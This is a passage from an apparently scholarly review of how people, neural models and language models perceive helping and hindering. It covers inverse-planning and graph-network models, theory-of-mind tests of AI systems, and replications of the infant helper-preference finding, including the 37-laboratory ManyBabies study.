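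Malik and Isik tested the trained model on 100 animations with new layouts and with goals that had not occurred in training. SocialGNN gave the raters' most common answer 76% of the time, as Garcia and Isik (2025) report in *Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception*. Guessing would give 33%. A network with the same inputs but no graph reached 48%, and adding a list of which items were touching did not help it on the standard scenes. SocialGNN did worse when Malik and Isik deleted the edges between agents and objects but kept those between agents. Its performance seems to depend on processing each contact as a relation between two particular things, and on having information about what the agents are doing to the objects around them.

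The competing model was SIMPLE, the inverse-planning model with simulated physics. It did better than SocialGNN on the 100 new scenes, with 83% accuracy, but worse on scenes like those in SocialGNN's training set. It also needed thousands of times as much computing power.

Accuracy measures only whether a model matches the most common answer, so Malik and Isik also compared the models with the full spread of ratings. For every pair of animations, they measured how differently people had rated the two and how differently each model represented them. If the two measures correlate, scenes that people rated similarly tend to have similar representations in the model.

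| Correlation with people's ratings | SocialGNN | SIMPLE |
|---|---|---|
| Standard scenes | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| Standard scenes, after removing what the other model predicts | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| New layouts and goals | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| New layouts and goals, after removing what the other model predicts | 0.34 | 0.33 |

SocialGNN's lead on the standard scenes disappeared on the new ones, and was probably due in large part to its training. It had learned from 300 human-labelled animations of the same kind as the standard scenes, while SIMPLE had not been trained on human ratings. The comparison also used SocialGNN's rich internal summary but only three output probabilities from SIMPLE, which may have put SIMPLE at a disadvantage.

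The second and fourth rows of the table show that each model predicts something about people's ratings that the other does not. If people relied only on inferring agents' plans, or only on relational cues, one of these unique contributions should be close to zero, provided that the models represent the two theories well. That is a large assumption, because SocialGNN handles some cases poorly, notably agents competing for the same object. Malik and Isik concluded that people use both perception and reasoning about minds.

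A later brain-imaging study supports a mixture of the two explanations. Malik, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Bottom-up and generative computations uniquely explain neural responses across the social brain*, scanned people watching 50 of the animations and analysed the data from 25 of them. They expected SocialGNN to match activity in the posterior superior temporal sulcus, which responds to visible interactions, and SIMPLE to match activity in the temporoparietal junction, which responds when people think about others' beliefs. In the right hemisphere, each model explained some of the activity in both areas that the other did not.

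The models did differ in timing, with SocialGNN's match rising early in the ten-second clips and then falling, while SIMPLE's grew steadily. The analysis was exploratory, and the difference was statistically clear only in the first area, but the pattern fits the idea that viewers begin with relational cues and work out goals as a scene develops. Because the researchers chose clips on which the two models disagreed, the study is better evidence that both kinds of processing occur than of how much each contributes to ordinary scenes.

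### Getting the cues from video

SocialGNN starts from exact positions and contacts supplied by the animation software. An eye or a camera has to extract them from an image, and two studies from 2025 show how much of this information can be extracted.

Qin and Isik (2025), in *Simple 3D Pose Features Support Human and Machine Social Scene Understanding*, used 250 silent three-second clips of two people doing everyday things. Software estimated the three-dimensional positions of 45 points on each body, giving 270 numbers per clip. The researchers reduced these to 12 numbers that describe each person's position and the direction they were facing. They used regression to predict how people had rated the clips on the size of the scene, the distance between the two people, and how much the two were facing each other, communicating or acting together physically.

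The 12 numbers did almost as well as the 270, with correlations only 0.03 lower on average. A flat version without depth did much worse, with correlations dropping by 0.29. The full set of body points predicted whether people were acting together better than 98% of more than 350 vision networks, and predicted communication better than 76% of them. Adding the 12 numbers to the networks' features improved predictions of all five ratings, so most of these networks were missing simple information about where people stand and which way they face.

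Facing direction unsurprisingly predicts ratings of facing. It also helps to predict whether two people are communicating, which is better evidence for the cue-based view. But the ratings did not include helping or hindering, and Qin and Isik think judgments about intentions probably require more than these features. Their method also averages each person's pose over the whole clip, which discards the order of events that mattered so much in Heider and Simmel's reversed film.

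Garcia and Isik adjusted several existing video networks to better match human judgments of whole videos, then tested them on shapes that do help and hinder each other. They collected 49,484 judgments by showing 245 people sets of three clips from the same collection of 250 and asking them to focus on what the people in the clips were doing and pick the odd one out. The adjustment moved clips that people grouped together closer in each network's internal representation and moved the odd one out farther away. It changed fewer than 2% of each network's parameters and used no information about why any clip was the odd one out.

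They then froze one of the networks, V-JEPA 2.1, and gave it the PHASE animations, which contain no faces or bodies. A simple classifier trained on its representations correctly labelled 81% of the 100 test animations as friendly, neutral or adversarial. Before the adjustment, the same procedure had labelled 55% correctly. With 100 animations, the margin of error runs from 72% to 87%, so the result can't be distinguished from those of SocialGNN and SIMPLE.

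Garcia and Isik call this "zero-shot" transfer, but only the representation transferred without examples. The classifier learned to name the relationship from 400 labelled PHASE animations. It had the same examples before and after, so the improvement must come from the human judgments about everyday clips. A video network that does no explicit planning can evidently learn features that separate friendly from hostile shapes.

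It is harder to tell whether those features are only visual cues. People may group two clips together because both show someone comforting a friend, which is a judgment about intentions. If so, 49,484 such judgments contain a good deal of information about goals, and the network may have learned the results of people's reasoning without doing any reasoning itself.

### Fast answers learned from slow reasoning

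Researchers who study inverse planning call this possibility amortised inference. Just as an accountant spreads a large cost over many years, amortised inference spreads a large computation over many questions. *Learning Stochastic Inverses* (Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman, 2013) describes the approach as doing computation in advance so that a system can answer a wide range of later questions quickly.

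For goal inference, the training can work as follows. A programmer picks a goal at random, has a planner generate the actions of an agent with that goal, and repeats this many thousands of times. A network then learns to go in the other direction, from actions to goals. Its training minimises

average over simulated scenes of KL( P(goal | actions) ‖ Q(goal | actions) )

where P is the probability that exact Bayesian reasoning would give to each goal, Q is the probability that the network gives, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far Q is from P. Nobody has to calculate P. It is enough to reward the network for giving high probability to the goal that actually generated each scene, because over many scenes this pushes Q towards P. Once trained, the network could see a large agent push a small one towards a flower and answer "probably helping" at once, without simulating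 what a helper or a hinderer would have done.

Defenders of inverse planning have good reason to like this idea, since their models are slower than people. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that SIMPLE requires too much computation to be a realistic account of quick social perception, and suggest that people's fast recognition may be amortised. SIMPLE already uses a trained network to shortlist hypotheses before simulating them.

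Jha, Le and colleagues (2023) built a system of this mixed kind for a help-or-hinder game in *Neural Amortized Inference for Nested Multi-agent Reasoning*. Ten blocks are scattered on a grid. Alice wants to put two particular blocks together, and Bob wants either to help or to hinder her but doesn't know which two. An observer has to consider 45 possible pairs and two possible attitudes for Bob, which makes 90 hypotheses. In the amortised version, a network uses Alice's moves to propose a few likely pairs, and a planner then checks how well each hypothesis explains what both players did.

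The system checked only six of the 90 hypotheses but was about as accurate as one that checked them all. The network alone identified Alice's goal only about 17% of the time, which is far above the 2% expected from chance but too low to serve as a final answer. A different network, trained to label Bob's goal directly without a planner, did poorly. In this game, at least, learned intuition helped narrow down the possibilities, but planning was needed to choose among them.

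### Telling amortised inference from a plain cue model

A cue-based model and a fully amortised one can have the same structure. Both map movements to a label without planning when they answer. They differ in what training has taught them to approximate.

SocialGNN shows that it can be hard to separate the use of visual cues from inverse planning. Malik and Isik argue that SocialGNN is not just a neural version of inverse planning, because it and SIMPLE account for different parts of people's ratings. That is good evidence that SocialGNN has not reproduced SIMPLE. But SocialGNN learned from people's answers. If people reached those answers by reasoning about goals in a way that SIMPLE only approximates, SocialGNN may be an amortised version of that reasoning.

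One useful test for machines is a scene in which the planning model and the obvious visual cue give different answers. The 2009 maze experiment included one, in which adults judged a single push towards the flower to be helping but the planning model did not. A network trained on that model's output should reproduce the model's answer, while a network that relies on the direction of the push should give the same answer as the adults.

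This test is less useful for people, because nobody knows exactly which planner they would be amortising. Researchers can look instead for signs that people reuse earlier reasoning. Gershman and Goodman (2014) did this in *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, using a puzzle about army officers whom an enemy was trying to bribe. Participants estimated who would defect, given what others in the chain of command had done. One question was a step towards answering a harder one. When the easier question came first, people's answers to the two questions were modestly correlated (0.28), and in a second experiment they also answered the harder question faster. Neither effect appeared when the easier question came later.

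A help-or-hinder version would ask viewers what Small wants before asking whether Large is helping. If viewers use their first answer to reach the second, any mistake about Small's goal should carry over, and they should answer the second question faster than viewers who were asked only that question. If they judge helping or hindering directly from the movements, the first answer should make no difference. Carried-over mistakes alone would not show which explanation is right, because people also like to be consistent, but a wish to be consistent would not obviously make them answer faster.

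The pattern of errors may also help distinguish the two accounts. Dasgupta, Schulz and colleagues (2020), in *A theory of learning to infer*, argue that people's quick probability judgments come from a learned system adapted to the questions it usually meets. By changing the mix of questions, they could make people give too little weight either to new evidence or to what was likely beforehand. Viewers who have practised on scenes with uninformative movements should therefore rely too heavily on how common helping is, even when a later scene is clear. A cue-based learner would also adjust its weights if someone told it the right answers. Without that feedback, the accounts make different predictions, because an amortised learner can still train on its own slow conclusions.

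For the same reason, unfamiliar scenes are most informative when viewers get a second chance to answer. Suppose viewers learn that Large is too wide for the gap in the wall, so it can no longer be heading for the tree beyond. Hurried answers might be wrong whether viewers can plan or have only cues. With more time, viewers who can plan should correct themselves, and after several such scenes their hurried answers should improve without any feedback. Viewers who have only cues should keep making the same mistake.

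A network without a planner has no way to correct a wrong guess, however it was trained. In a driving simulation, Jha and colleagues trained their systems on three attentive drivers, then tested them with a fourth car or an inattentive driver. The system that could check its guesses by planning still predicted the cars' next moves much better than the network that had only learned to predict them.

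## Whether matching people's answers is enough

A planner, a list of visual cues and a network that has learned shortcuts can all label a scene as helping. Matching people's labels is enough to show that a machine has theory of mind if that means giving the answers people give, but it is only partial evidence if that means reaching those answers as people do. Researchers have debated which meaning to use mostly in relation to language models and short written stories, but their arguments apply just as well to animated shapes.

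### The case for judging by answers

Kosinski (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, tested eleven language models on false-belief stories, in which a character believes something the reader knows is false. In one story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She has never seen the bag before and doesn't look inside. The model has to complete one sentence about what Sam will see when she opens the bag and another about what she tells a friend she has found. The right answers are popcorn and chocolate.

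A model could get the second answer right by assuming that characters are always mistaken. Kosinski therefore added three versions of each story in which the character knows the truth, for example because Sam looks inside before reading the label. He then swapped the popcorn and the chocolate in all four versions. To solve one task, a model had to complete all 16 sentences correctly. GPT-4 solved 75% of the 40 tasks, about as many as six-year-olds solve under more lenient scoring. Without the true-belief versions, an older model, GPT-3-davinci-003, would have scored 60% instead of 20%.

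Kosinski suggests that GPT-4 may have been tracking what the characters believed, and borrows an argument from the mathematician Alan Turing. Nobody can observe another person's thoughts, so people rely on others' behavior when they assume that others think. Turing called this a "polite convention", and Kosinski sees little practical point in withholding it from machines. He also thinks it does not matter that a network only follows rules. He imagines a copy of someone's brain in which a clerk with a rule book does the work of each neuron. No clerk knows what the person is thinking, but Kosinski holds that the copy as a whole would still have the person's abilities, including theory of mind.

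Kosinski, quoted in PsyPost (2025), argues that because people's words depend on their reasoning and emotions, a language model that predicts those words must model the processes behind them. This claim is too strong, since SocialGNN predicted people's labels fairly well without any planning.

De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, go further than Kosinski and treat acting as if one has a skill as equivalent to having it. On that definition, the only question left is how widely a machine's answers match people's. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, provided some of the best early evidence on this. They compared GPT-4 and two other models with people on false beliefs, irony, hints, faux pas and stories involving misdirection. GPT-4 did at least as well as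 people on everything except faux pas. A trick that works for one kind of story is unlikely to work for all of them, so this is better evidence than a high score on false beliefs alone. But Strachan and colleagues do not think matching is enough, and caution that similar answers need not come from similar thinking.

### Three things the claim can mean

Hu and colleagues describe a person who sees an action A and attributes a mental state M using a procedure f, and a machine that sees the same action and attributes M′ using a procedure f′. Behaviour matching requires only that M′ = M, while computation matching also requires that f′ = f. A third standard adds that the procedure must reason back from actions to mental states, using a theory of how mental states cause actions. Inverse planning is one candidate, but Hu and colleagues leave open whether it is the right one.

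They illustrate the difference with multiplication. Suppose a machine looks up products in a table, and its builders add an entry whenever it gets one wrong. Its scores improve steadily, which should satisfy anyone who only wants correct products, but the machine is no closer to knowing how to multiply.

Their other example is the mirror test, in which psychologists put a red mark on the forehead of a child or an animal and place it in front of a mirror. If it reaches for its own forehead, they conclude that it recognises itself. An engineer could build a robot that raises an arm to its forehead whenever its camera detects a red dot. The robot would pass, but nobody should conclude from this that it recognises itself or that the test is useless for children.

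*A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Sarıtaş, Tezören and Durmazkeser, 2025) summarises a dilemma that Kosinski posed. Either the standard tests are valid and the models that pass them have theory of mind, or the models lack it and psychologists have to rethink their tests. The robot shows a third possibility, which is that a test can be informative about children but not about machines. A four-year-old who passes a false-belief test has not read thousands of similar stories, whereas a language model probably has.

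### Tests that measure something else

A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is supposed to measure. Hu and colleagues point out that a theory-of-mind test can fall short of this if a machine passes without the ability, or has the ability but fails for some other reason.

A test score can overstate or understate a model's social reasoning, and both happened when Strachan and colleagues tested models on faux pas. In one story, Lisa calls her friend's curtains horrible just after the friend has put them up, and the model is asked whether Lisa knew they were new. The correct answer to this type of question was always no. LLaMA2-70B, the weakest of the three models on other tests, outscored people. Strachan and colleagues then wrote new stories, including some in which the speaker probably did know, and LLaMA2 treated these much like stories that gave no indication either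 way. Its high score apparently came from a tendency to answer that people don't know things. GPT-4 had done badly because it kept replying that there wasn't enough information to tell. When asked whether it was more likely that the speaker knew or didn't know, it was right every time. The original test had therefore ranked the two models in the wrong order. A help-or-hinder test in which every push was helpful would likewise give a high score to a model that always answered "helping".

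Many negative findings come from altered stories. Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, made Sam's bag transparent so she could see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 still expected her to believe the label. Hu and colleagues think much of the disagreement in the field comes from researchers relying on different kinds of evidence. Those who credit models with theory of mind mostly rely on matched answers to standard stories. Those who deny it mostly rely on altered stories to show that models reach their answers differently from people, and both sets of findings can be correct.

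The altered stories also have validity problems. Kosinski objected that a model might fail because it doesn't understand that people can see through transparent plastic, not because it can't reason about minds. Hu and colleagues accept this possibility and add that harder stories put more demands on memory and physical reasoning. Strachan and colleagues gave altered stories to 757 people, who failed on half of the alterations. The models did considerably worse, so there is still a difference to explain, but a model's failure on an altered story means little until researchers have tested people on the same story.

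Researchers also can't reliably reuse their altered stories. Once they have published the stories, or typed them into a company's chatbot, the company may train its next version on them. Hu and colleagues call this "training away" a test. The new version may then pass only because it was trained on those stories, just as the multiplication table passes once its builders have added the missing entry. New stories help only until they too enter the training data. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend testing openly available models, which nobody can change between one test and the next.

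De Haan and colleagues wrote new stories based on Ullman's alterations, in case newer models had been trained on the originals. Models that reason at length before answering, such as GPT-5, handled the changes consistently better than models that do not, so the failures of 2023 are a poor guide to later systems. De Haan and colleagues attribute the improvement to finding the right answer more reliably, and doubt that the models have acquired a new kind of reasoning about minds. Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, ask for a harder test, with tasks whose whole pattern is unlike anything in the published literature, because a model can learn the pattern of a false-belief story as easily as its details.

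### How much a lookup table proves

The lookup table shows that passing a fixed test is not the same as having an ability. It is a much weaker objection to the idea that having the ability means matching people's answers across an open-ended range of situations. A table of products for two-digit numbers needs 8,100 entries, which is easy to store, but one for ten-digit numbers needs about 8 × 10¹⁹. A machine that can multiply any two ten-digit numbers a sceptic picks must therefore be calculating somehow. Similarly, a machine that correctly labels kinds of helping it has never encountered cannot be relying on stored scenes alone.

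Real lookup tables fail to match people's answers, as a defender of behaviour matching can point out, but an imaginary table with an entry for every possible scene would succeed. The defender must either say that this table understands helping, which is hard to believe, or say that answers are only our evidence for the ability. The second reply is more sensible, but it concedes that the ability is more than the answers.

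We have evidence besides answers about how other people reason. People have similar brains and childhoods, so anyone who works out what a climber wants before calling a push helpful has some reason to think that other viewers do the same. That reason does not extend to machines. *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* reports that GPT-4 judged 93% of sixth-order statements correctly, compared with 82% for adults. In these statements, one character thinks something about what another believes, and so on through six layers. The paper still draws no firm conclusion about theory of mind, partly because language models develop so differently from people.

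### Whether people would pass

Requiring a machine to match people's computation as well as their answers would not always rule out lookup tables, because Hu and colleagues acknowledge that people sometimes use them too. Most adults remember that seven eights are 56 and do not work it out. Someone who has often seen one person push another up a hill may recognise help just as directly.

People meet the standard f′ = f by definition, because f is whatever they do. But nobody knows what f is, and it may be several procedures that people use on different occasions. The stricter standard requires reasoning backwards from a theory, so people could fail it whenever they take a shortcut. A fairer version would test what an observer can do when the shortcut is unavailable. For example, an adult who forgets what seven times eight is can work it out by addition, but a machine that has only a multiplication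 table can't work out a missing entry.

It isn't obvious that a machine has to reason as people do to have theory of mind. Kosinski notes that insects, birds and mammals evolved wings independently, and all of them fly. If a machine worked out goals by a general and reliable method that no human uses, refusing to credit it with theory of mind would look like prejudice. Matching human computation is the right standard for a scientist using the machine as a model of human thought, but generality matters more to someone who wants to know whether it will judge new scenes correctly.

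### Whether success carries over

If theory of mind consists in matching people across varied tasks, a machine that matches people on one task should match them on others. In August 2026, Zhang and colleagues checked this by giving their nine vision-language models the Director Task as well as the triangle animations. In the Director Task, the model sees three blocks of different sizes on a table, and a partition hides one of them from a "director" on the far side. If the director asks for the largest block and the largest is the hidden one, the director must mean the medium block.

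Each model saw twelve scenes. With one prompt, it had to identify which blocks the director could see, and with another, it had to choose which block to move. With a third, it had to state what the director could see before choosing a block. The table gives the number of correct answers out of twelve and each model's average intention score from the triangle test.

| Model | States what the director sees | Chooses the right block | Chooses the right block after stating the view | Intention score, 0 to 5 |
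|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 12 | 12 | 12 | 2.92 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 10 | 0 | 12 | 3.08 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8 | 0 | 10 | 3.00 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 2.17 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 11 | 1 | 2 | 2.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 0 | 10 | 1.25 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 6 | 0 | 8 | 2.92 |
| Grok 4.3 | 7 | 0 | 6 | 1.00 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 5 | 0 | 4 | 1.83 |

Seven models never chose the right block until they had stated the director's view, and GPT-5.4 did not choose it even then. When Zhang and colleagues removed the partition, all seven models they rechecked picked the right block every time, so the failures were not caused by trouble seeing the blocks.

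Adults make this mistake as well. In earlier studies, they were about 44 percentage points better at saying what the director could see than at acting on it. The average gap for the nine models was 59 points. Gemini 3.0 Pro's perfect score is therefore better than human performance, and would fail a strict test of matching people. On the triangles, the same model scored well below the adult average of 4.3.

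The study cannot establish whether success on one test predicts success on the other. Zhang and colleagues report a rank correlation of −0.19, which means little with only nine models. Their Director Task measure is also unsuitable for this comparison because it subtracts the second column from the first. The second column is nearly all zeros, so a model ranks worse when it describes the director's view more accurately. Ranking the models by the third column instead gives a correlation of about 0.5 with how closely their triangle descriptions resemble adults', which suggests that the two abilities are positively related, but with nine models this could also be chance.

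Zhang and colleagues also showed four of the models the triangle clips in reverse. The intention score fell only slightly, from 2.65 to 2.56. That alone is weak evidence against the models, because nearly everyone who saw Heider and Simmel's film backwards still saw human action. But reversing the film changed the viewers' stories a great deal, whereas the models' descriptions fitted the original scripts about as well as before (1.06 out of 3, compared with 1.08). The models seem to have made little use of the order of events.

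In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) tightened the comparison by using two tasks with the same logic. In one, Jason stands beside a box, fifty steps from a basket. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, had to predict which he would open, given which fruit he liked and what he believed was in each. The other task replaced the fruits with film genres and the containers with two screenings, one starting in 5 minutes and the other in 90. The researchers tested all 243 combinations of beliefs, likes and actual contents.

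In both tasks, GPT-4o's predictions agreed best with a rule-based model of human reasoning that took account of beliefs, desires and costs, so it did well by the standard of matching answers on a single task. But its predictions about fruit correlated at only 0.48 with its equivalent predictions about films. When it inferred what Jason liked from what he did, the correlation was 0.18, though for his beliefs it was 0.78. Muchovej and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o has no abstract theory that it applies to both tasks. Their consistency standard is appealing because it deliberately avoids any comparison with people, but it leaves open how consistent people would be. People might also answer the two tasks differently, since waiting 85 minutes for a better film may not put someone off in the same way as a fifty-step walk.

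### Evidence about the computation

Researchers can also try to find out more directly how a machine reaches its answers. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) fitted the same mathematical models of strategy to the choices that people and language models made in repeated games. In rock-paper-scissors, the opponents were programs that reasoned about the other player to different depths. GPT-5 adjusted its own depth of reasoning to suit the opponent and outperformed the human players.

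Doing well in the other game does not show that a model can predict its opponent. Players chose whether to work or shirk while a program chose whether to inspect them. Prompting Gemini 2.0 Flash to predict the program's choice before making its own raised its average payoff from 14.2 to 22.4, although its predictions were worse than chance. Groups that switched choices more often tended to earn more, so the prompt may have helped by making the model less repetitive.

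Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, studied attention heads in two smaller open models, mainly Qwen2.5-14B. Attention heads carry information from one part of a text to another. The researchers ran a model on two nearly identical stories, copied a single head's output from one run into the other, and measured how much the answer changed. One group of heads responded to whether a character's belief was out of date. A mostly separate group, later in the network, retrieved the old or new location accordingly.

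The first group had the same function when no mind was involved. It responded to a photograph taken before an object moved and, in a computer program, to a copied list that keeps its old contents when the original changes. The researchers then added the signal that marks a photograph as out of date while the model was processing a story about a belief. This pushed the model towards the opposite answer slightly more strongly than the signal from belief stories did. Transfer in most other directions was weaker, so the mechanism may not be the whole explanation.

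The model evidently wasn't just recalling familiar stories, but it probably wasn't doing what people do either, since one region of the human brain responds much more to false beliefs than to out-of-date photographs. Sahin and colleagues have found a general procedure for noticing that a record no longer fits the world. That procedure is enough to say where Sam thinks the popcorn is, but it wouldn't be enough to tell helping from hindering, because an observer who knows exactly what the climber believes still has to work out what the climber wants.

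## Which infant findings have replicated

Since 2007, researchers have repeated the hill study and similar experiments with the box and ball scenarios. Some found that infants preferred the helper, but others found no preference, including a group of 37 laboratories that ran by far the largest replication.

### Successes and failures before the large study

Most of the early confirmations came from the researchers who made the original finding. In 2010, Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom showed the hill events to three-month-olds, who are too young to reach reliably, and timed how long they looked at each character afterwards. The infants looked longer at the helper than at the hinderer. The researchers concluded that babies this young are put off by hinderers more than they are drawn to helpers.

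Hamlin and Wynn added the other two scenarios in 2011. In the ball scenario, a puppet drops a ball it has been playing with, and a second puppet gives it back while a third runs off with it. In the box scenario, a puppet struggles to open a box with a toy inside, and a second puppet helps while a third gets in the way. Ten of 12 five-month-olds reached for the puppet that had returned the ball, and 75% of nine-month-olds reached for the one that had helped with the box.

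Other groups also had some success. In 2015, Scola and colleagues showed the ball scenario on a screen to children aged one to three, and the children preferred the helper. Chae and Song reported in 2018 that infants give bad behaviour more weight than good when they form expectations about an agent. Because this result concerns expectations, it is stronger evidence that infants distinguish good from bad behaviour than that they prefer helpers.

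Several studies since 2015 have failed to replicate infants' preference for helpers over hinderers. Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues (2015), in *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers*, tested nine-month-olds twice with the box scenario, using a different group of experimenters each time. They followed the published methods as closely as they could in the first attempt and slightly changed the puppets and procedure in the second. Neither attempt found a significant preference. Cowell and Decety (2015) found none in the hill scenario with children between one and two, but they were also recording brain activity, and the long sessions may have tired the children. Nighbor and colleagues (2017) found none in infants aged 5 to 16 months, and *Social evaluation and imitation of prosocial and antisocial agents* (2020) reports none at 9 or 14 months.

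People who believe in an effect can always suspect that a failed replication was badly done. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, took unusual care to guard against that objection. They used animated hill videos made by Brandon Woo and Hamlin, and a procedure the two recommended. They tested 24 pilot infants, sent Hamlin recordings, made the changes Hamlin suggested, and began the experiment only after Hamlin had confirmed that their procedure was close enough to the original. The journal agreed to publish the paper before its reviewers had seen the results.

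Thirty-two infants of about 15 months watched three helping and three hindering events. Sixteen then reached for the helper and 16 for the hinderer. Including the five infants excluded for inattention would have made the split 20 to 17, still close to chance.

These infants may not have seen enough events. Each saw six, whereas in 2007 Hamlin's group continued the events until the infant lost interest, measured as a 50% fall in looking time. Looking times here fell by only 22%. But the infants whose looking times fell furthest were no more likely to choose the helper, although a check with only 32 infants could easily miss a modest relationship.

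The result rules out a preference in this set-up close to the 93% found in 2007, but the sample was too small to rule out a weaker one. If 64% of infants preferred the helper, 16 or fewer in a group of 32 would still choose it about 7% of the time.

Schlingloff and colleagues also report results from Woo and Hamlin, who used the animations too. Of 32 infants older than 12 months, 23 chose the helper, which is unlikely to be chance. Only 21 of 32 eight-month-olds and 15 of 32 ten-month-olds did, and neither result is statistically significant. Hamlin's laboratory therefore could not reliably find the preference with animated hill videos at roughly the ages tested in 2007.

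The table lists these results with two later ones, from the 37-laboratory study and the first experiment in *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* (Woo, Tsang and Hamlin, 2026).

| Study | Scenario | Age in months | Show | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom, 2007 | Hill | 6 and 10 | Live | Reaching | 26 of 28 chose the helper |
| Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom, 2010 | Hill | 3 | Live | Looking | Looked longer at the helper |
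| Hamlin and Wynn, 2011 | Ball | 5 | Live | Reaching | 10 of 12 chose the helper |
| Hamlin and Wynn, 2011 | Box | 9 | Live | Reaching | 75% chose the helper |
| Salvadori and colleagues, 2015 | Box | 9 | Live | Reaching | No significant preference in either attempt |
| Cowell and Decety, 2015 | Hill | 12 to 24 | Video | Manual choice | No significant preference |
| Scola and colleagues, 2015 | Ball | 12 to 36 | Video | Manual choice | Preferred the helper |
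| Woo and Hamlin, unpublished | Hill | 8 | Video | Reaching | 21 of 32 chose the helper |
| Woo and Hamlin, unpublished | Hill | 10 | Video | Reaching | 15 of 32 chose the helper |
| Woo and Hamlin, unpublished | Hill | Over 12 | Video | Reaching | 23 of 32 chose the helper |
| Schlingloff and colleagues, 2020 | Hill | 14 to 16 | Video | Reaching | 16 of 32 chose the helper |
| 37 laboratories, 2024 | Hill | 5.5 to 10.5 | Video | Reaching | 149 of 302 chose the helper |
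| Woo and colleagues, 2026 | Ball | 11 | Video, at home | Looking | 22 of 24 looked longer at the helper |

The table doesn't show whether the different results for live puppets and films are due to the presentation or to the laboratory. All the successful live shows came from Hamlin and Hamlin's collaborators, and the one outside group that used live puppets, Salvadori's, found no effect.

### Averaging the experiments

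A meta-analysis, which combines many experiments statistically, can be more informative than a list of individual findings. Margoni and Surian (2018), in *Infants’ Evaluation of Prosocial and Antisocial Agents*, gathered 61 results from 26 published and unpublished studies, covering 1,244 children aged 4 to 32 months. They included only studies in which the child acted, for example by reaching for a character or giving it a treat. The experiments covered fairness, giving and comforting as well as helping.

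On average, 68% of the children chose the character that had behaved well, with a 95% confidence interval from 64% to 72%. The average was 70% in published studies and 64% in unpublished ones, as one would expect if researchers and journals tend to leave disappointing results unpublished. When Margoni and Surian corrected for this, their overall estimate fell to 64%. They also found larger effects in small samples and in work from Hamlin's laboratory, which supplied 30 of the 61 results.

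Many of these experiments tested only 16 infants, so at least 12 had to choose the helper for the result to reach the 5% significance threshold, even on a one-tailed test. If the true rate of choosing the helper were 64%, only about a quarter of such experiments would reach that threshold. If most published ones did, many failures would have to be missing from the literature. Margoni and Surian found signs of this in the spread of results from experiments of that size.

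The 2007 result is hard to reconcile even with the corrected average. If 64% of infants prefer helpers, at least 26 of 28 infants would choose the helper in only about one experiment in 2,000. Selective publication might partly explain this, since people hear about the experiment that came out best. Otherwise, something about the original puppets, procedure or experimenters must have produced a much stronger preference than in the average experiment, and nobody has established what.

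Children's preferences also varied with the type of scenario. About 77% preferred a character that gave things to one that took them, compared with 69% for fair sharing and 63% for a helper over a hinderer. Margoni and Surian counted returning an object as giving, which is what the helper does in the ball scenario. The 63% is therefore an average for helping in a narrower sense, which includes the hill and box scenarios.

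Tan (2024), in *Prosocial evaluation*, added newer studies and found a lower average: 58% of children chose the well-meaning character over the ill-meaning one in experiments that used manual choice. Live shows produced larger effects than films, a difference Margoni and Surian had not found. Studies from Hamlin's laboratory still tended to produce larger effects, but the difference was no longer statistically significant.

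Tan calculated that a study would need 224 infants to have an 80% chance of detecting a preference as weak as 58%. No study in the collection had come close to that number, so most of the failed studies in the table, and most of the successful ones, were too small to show whether a weak preference exists.

### The 37-laboratory study

Kelsey Lucca and colleagues, including Hamlin, organised a large study through ManyBabies, a network of laboratories that run the same infant experiment in many places. The study, often called ManyBabies 4, appeared online in November 2024 and in a journal issue dated 2025. The laboratories tested 1,018 infants between 5.5 and 10.5 months old and kept 567 of them in the analysis.

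All the infants watched films, so that every laboratory could show the same events. Infants in the social condition saw the hill events without the disputed bounce, while those in the control condition saw an inanimate object in place of the climber, as in the 2007 study. Afterwards, an experimenter offered each infant a choice between the two characters.

*Infants' social evaluation of helpers and hinderers* reports that 149 of 302 infants (49.34%) chose the helper in the social condition, while 148 of 265 (55.85%) chose the character that had pushed the object up in the control condition. Neither percentage differs significantly from 50% or from the other. If infants had been responding to help, the percentage in the social condition should have been well above the one in the control, but it was 6.5 percentage points lower.

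A result that does not differ from chance may only mean that the experiment was too small. Lucca and colleagues therefore also used Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predicted the data. In Schlingloff and colleagues' experiment, for example, 16 of 32 infants chose the helper. If infants choose at random, the probability of exactly that result is 14.0%. Schlingloff and colleagues compared chance with a hypothesis that treated every strength of preference, from no infants choosing the helper to all of them, as equally likely beforehand. Under that hypothesis, each of the 33 possible counts has a probability of 1 in 33, or 3.0%. The ratio of the two probabilities gives a Bayes factor of about 4.6 in favour of chance, which is moderate evidence.

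The same calculation for 149 of 302 gives about 13.5 to 1 in favour of chance. For the control condition it gives only about 2 to 1, so the data are only weak evidence on whether infants slightly prefer characters that push things up.

How strongly the data favour chance depends heavily on the rival hypothesis. People who believed in the helper preference expected something like the corrected average of 64%, and did not consider every strength equally likely. Against a rival that predicts exactly 64%, the data favour chance by about 700,000 to 1, because a definite prediction loses much more support when it is wrong.

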